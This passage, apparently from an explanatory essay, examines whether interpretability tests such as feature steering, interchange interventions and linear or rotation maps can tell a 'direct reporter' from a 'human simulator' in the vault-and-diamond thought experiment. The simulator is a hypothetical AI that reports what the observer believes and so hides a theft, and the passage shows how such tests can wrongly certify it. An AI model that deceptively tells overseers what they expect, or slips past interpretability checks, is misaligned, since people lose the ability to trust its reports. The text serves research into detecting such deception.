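$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4x-2)}}$$

The feature $x$ is 1 in a direct reporter if the diamond is in place, and 1 in a human simulator if the observer believes it is. Otherwise $x$ is 0. When the diamond is in place and nobody is deceived, $x$ is 1 in both reporters, and each answers "safe" with 88% probability. Raising $x$ by 0.1 increases this to 91.7%, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces it to 83.2%. Both features score about 0.42, well above Park and colleagues' threshold.

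A hidden theft doesn't separate the scores in this example either. The right answer is now "gone", so the relevant direction lowers $x$. The direct reporter starts from $x = 0$ and the simulator from $x = 1$, but the curve is equally steep at both points, so each feature again scores 0.42. The reporters' answers do differ before the push, when the direct reporter gives "gone" a probability of 88% and the simulator gives it 12%. A strong enough push on the observer prediction would make the simulator answer "gone" as well. The test would count that as hidden knowledge of the theft, even if the network contained no information about where the diamond was.

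### What a successful edit says about a variable

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses this gap between controlling a model and knowing what it represents. If pushing along a direction reliably makes a model more polite, the researcher can control politeness. But the direction might still mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Claiming that it is the model's politeness variable would require further evidence, such as the same effect on different kinds of text and predictable results when combined with other edits. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported.

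They also point out that a researcher can separate two concepts only by observing or creating cases in which one changes without the other. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method may recover a variable that tracks both, but the researcher can't tell which one it represents. Likewise, the diamond's presence and the observer's belief about it can't be separated as long as the observer is always right.

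A researcher could instead propose a complete algorithm, with separate variables for the diamond, the cover and the picture, and test it with interchange interventions. But if the map between the network and the algorithm is unrestricted, the map can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The earlier proof by Sutter and colleagues that any network can be mapped onto any algorithm assumes that each layer preserves all the information in the input and can produce any output if set to the right state. Under these assumptions, the map can identify the input from the internal state, calculate the algorithm's answer, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer.

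This also happens in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana as the recipient. Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible nonlinear maps between Pythia language models and an algorithm for this task. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. So testing a map on new cases can expose this problem, and here new names were enough. For the vault, the most important new cases are hidden thefts.

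The usual defence is to restrict the maps. With linear maps, the largest Pythia model's agreement with the algorithm rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively reassuring but couldn't turn the intuition into an argument for linear maps. In some cases, agreement under a linear map was also higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

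Geiger and colleagues defend the general approach. On their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a set of permitted maps, and the purpose of the explanation should guide which maps are permitted. Their example is a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. No group of individual neurons corresponded to "the first pair matches", but rotating the space of neuron values was enough to find such a variable. A rotation is a modest change, and later parts of a network can easily use information that is available linearly. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

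Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the absurd hypothesis that a language model chooses between "is" and "are" by the gender of the subject, as in "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B doesn't do this, but its internal state has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A linear map can link these two directions.

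To see how, let $x$ be $-1$ for a masculine subject and $+1$ for a feminine one, and let $y$ be $-1$ when the model favours "is" and $+1$ when it favours "are". Suppose the model never uses $x$ to choose the verb. The map replaces these two variables with

$$z_1 = x \qquad\qquad z_2 = y - x$$

Suppose we replace $z_1$ in a sentence about a man with its value from a sentence about a woman, and keep $z_2$ fixed. The original sentence has $x = -1$ and $y = -1$, so $z_2 = 0$. After the swap $x = 1$, and translating back gives $y = z_2 + x = 1$. The model now favours "are", as the hypothesis predicts. Holding $z_2$ fixed made $y$ change along with $x$, even though the edit seemed to change only gender.

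A map like this could make an evidence-only simulator look like a direct reporter. If $x$ stands for the diamond and $y$ for the observer prediction, setting the diamond to "absent" would also push the observer prediction towards "gone", so the simulator would give the right answer even with the camera covered. An edit that accidentally changes two variables has the same effect, but here the search for a good map would favour maps that do this, because it rewards agreement with the hypothesis.

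The same problem arises with plausible hypotheses. Many people carry a one when they add 27 and 64, and a language model might have a variable for this. Rotations had failed to find one in Llama-3.1-8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a direction along which changing the model's activations raised or lowered the answer by 10, as predicted. Deleting the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. The model could apparently add without them. A researcher could run a similar check on a reporter by erasing the supposed diamond variable after the predictor has computed the picture. If the answers to ordinary questions stay the same, the reporter probably wasn't using the variable. The check isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for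 a missing part, and the gated simulator would pass it because it does use the diamond variable.

Sutter and colleagues also describe an earlier dispute in *Parasite Features*. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an intervention is misleading if it succeeds by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses them isn't necessarily unfaithful. Sutter and colleagues object to combining two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation. This objection is easy to apply to gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English, but much harder to apply to the diamond and the observer's belief, which are closely related and may share most of their computation.

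Rotations are safer than more flexible linear maps, but not completely safe. They had some effect on the man-and-woman sentences, though less consistently. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can join unrelated directions under stricter conditions.

Geiger and colleagues give three criteria for what an internal variable represents. The variable must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the variable must be able to misrepresent the property. Patching and probing mostly test the first two criteria. A variable for the diamond and a variable for the observer's belief can both meet them in every ordinary case.

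The possibility of misrepresentation matters most when a fake hides a theft. Suppose the variable that a reporter reads still has the value "present". It might be a wrong representation of the diamond or a correct representation of the observer's belief. Geiger and colleagues note a similar choice when a network follows a simple algorithm with occasional errors. A researcher can say that the network follows the simple algorithm imperfectly, or that it perfectly follows a more complicated one that includes the errors. They suggest that the simpler description may be better if it predicts more, or if the larger system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them. A human simulator has no such tendency, because training never marked its answer about a hidden theft as wrong. Describing its variable as a slightly faulty record of the diamond would also predict the wrong answer in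 exactly the cases where people need the reporter.
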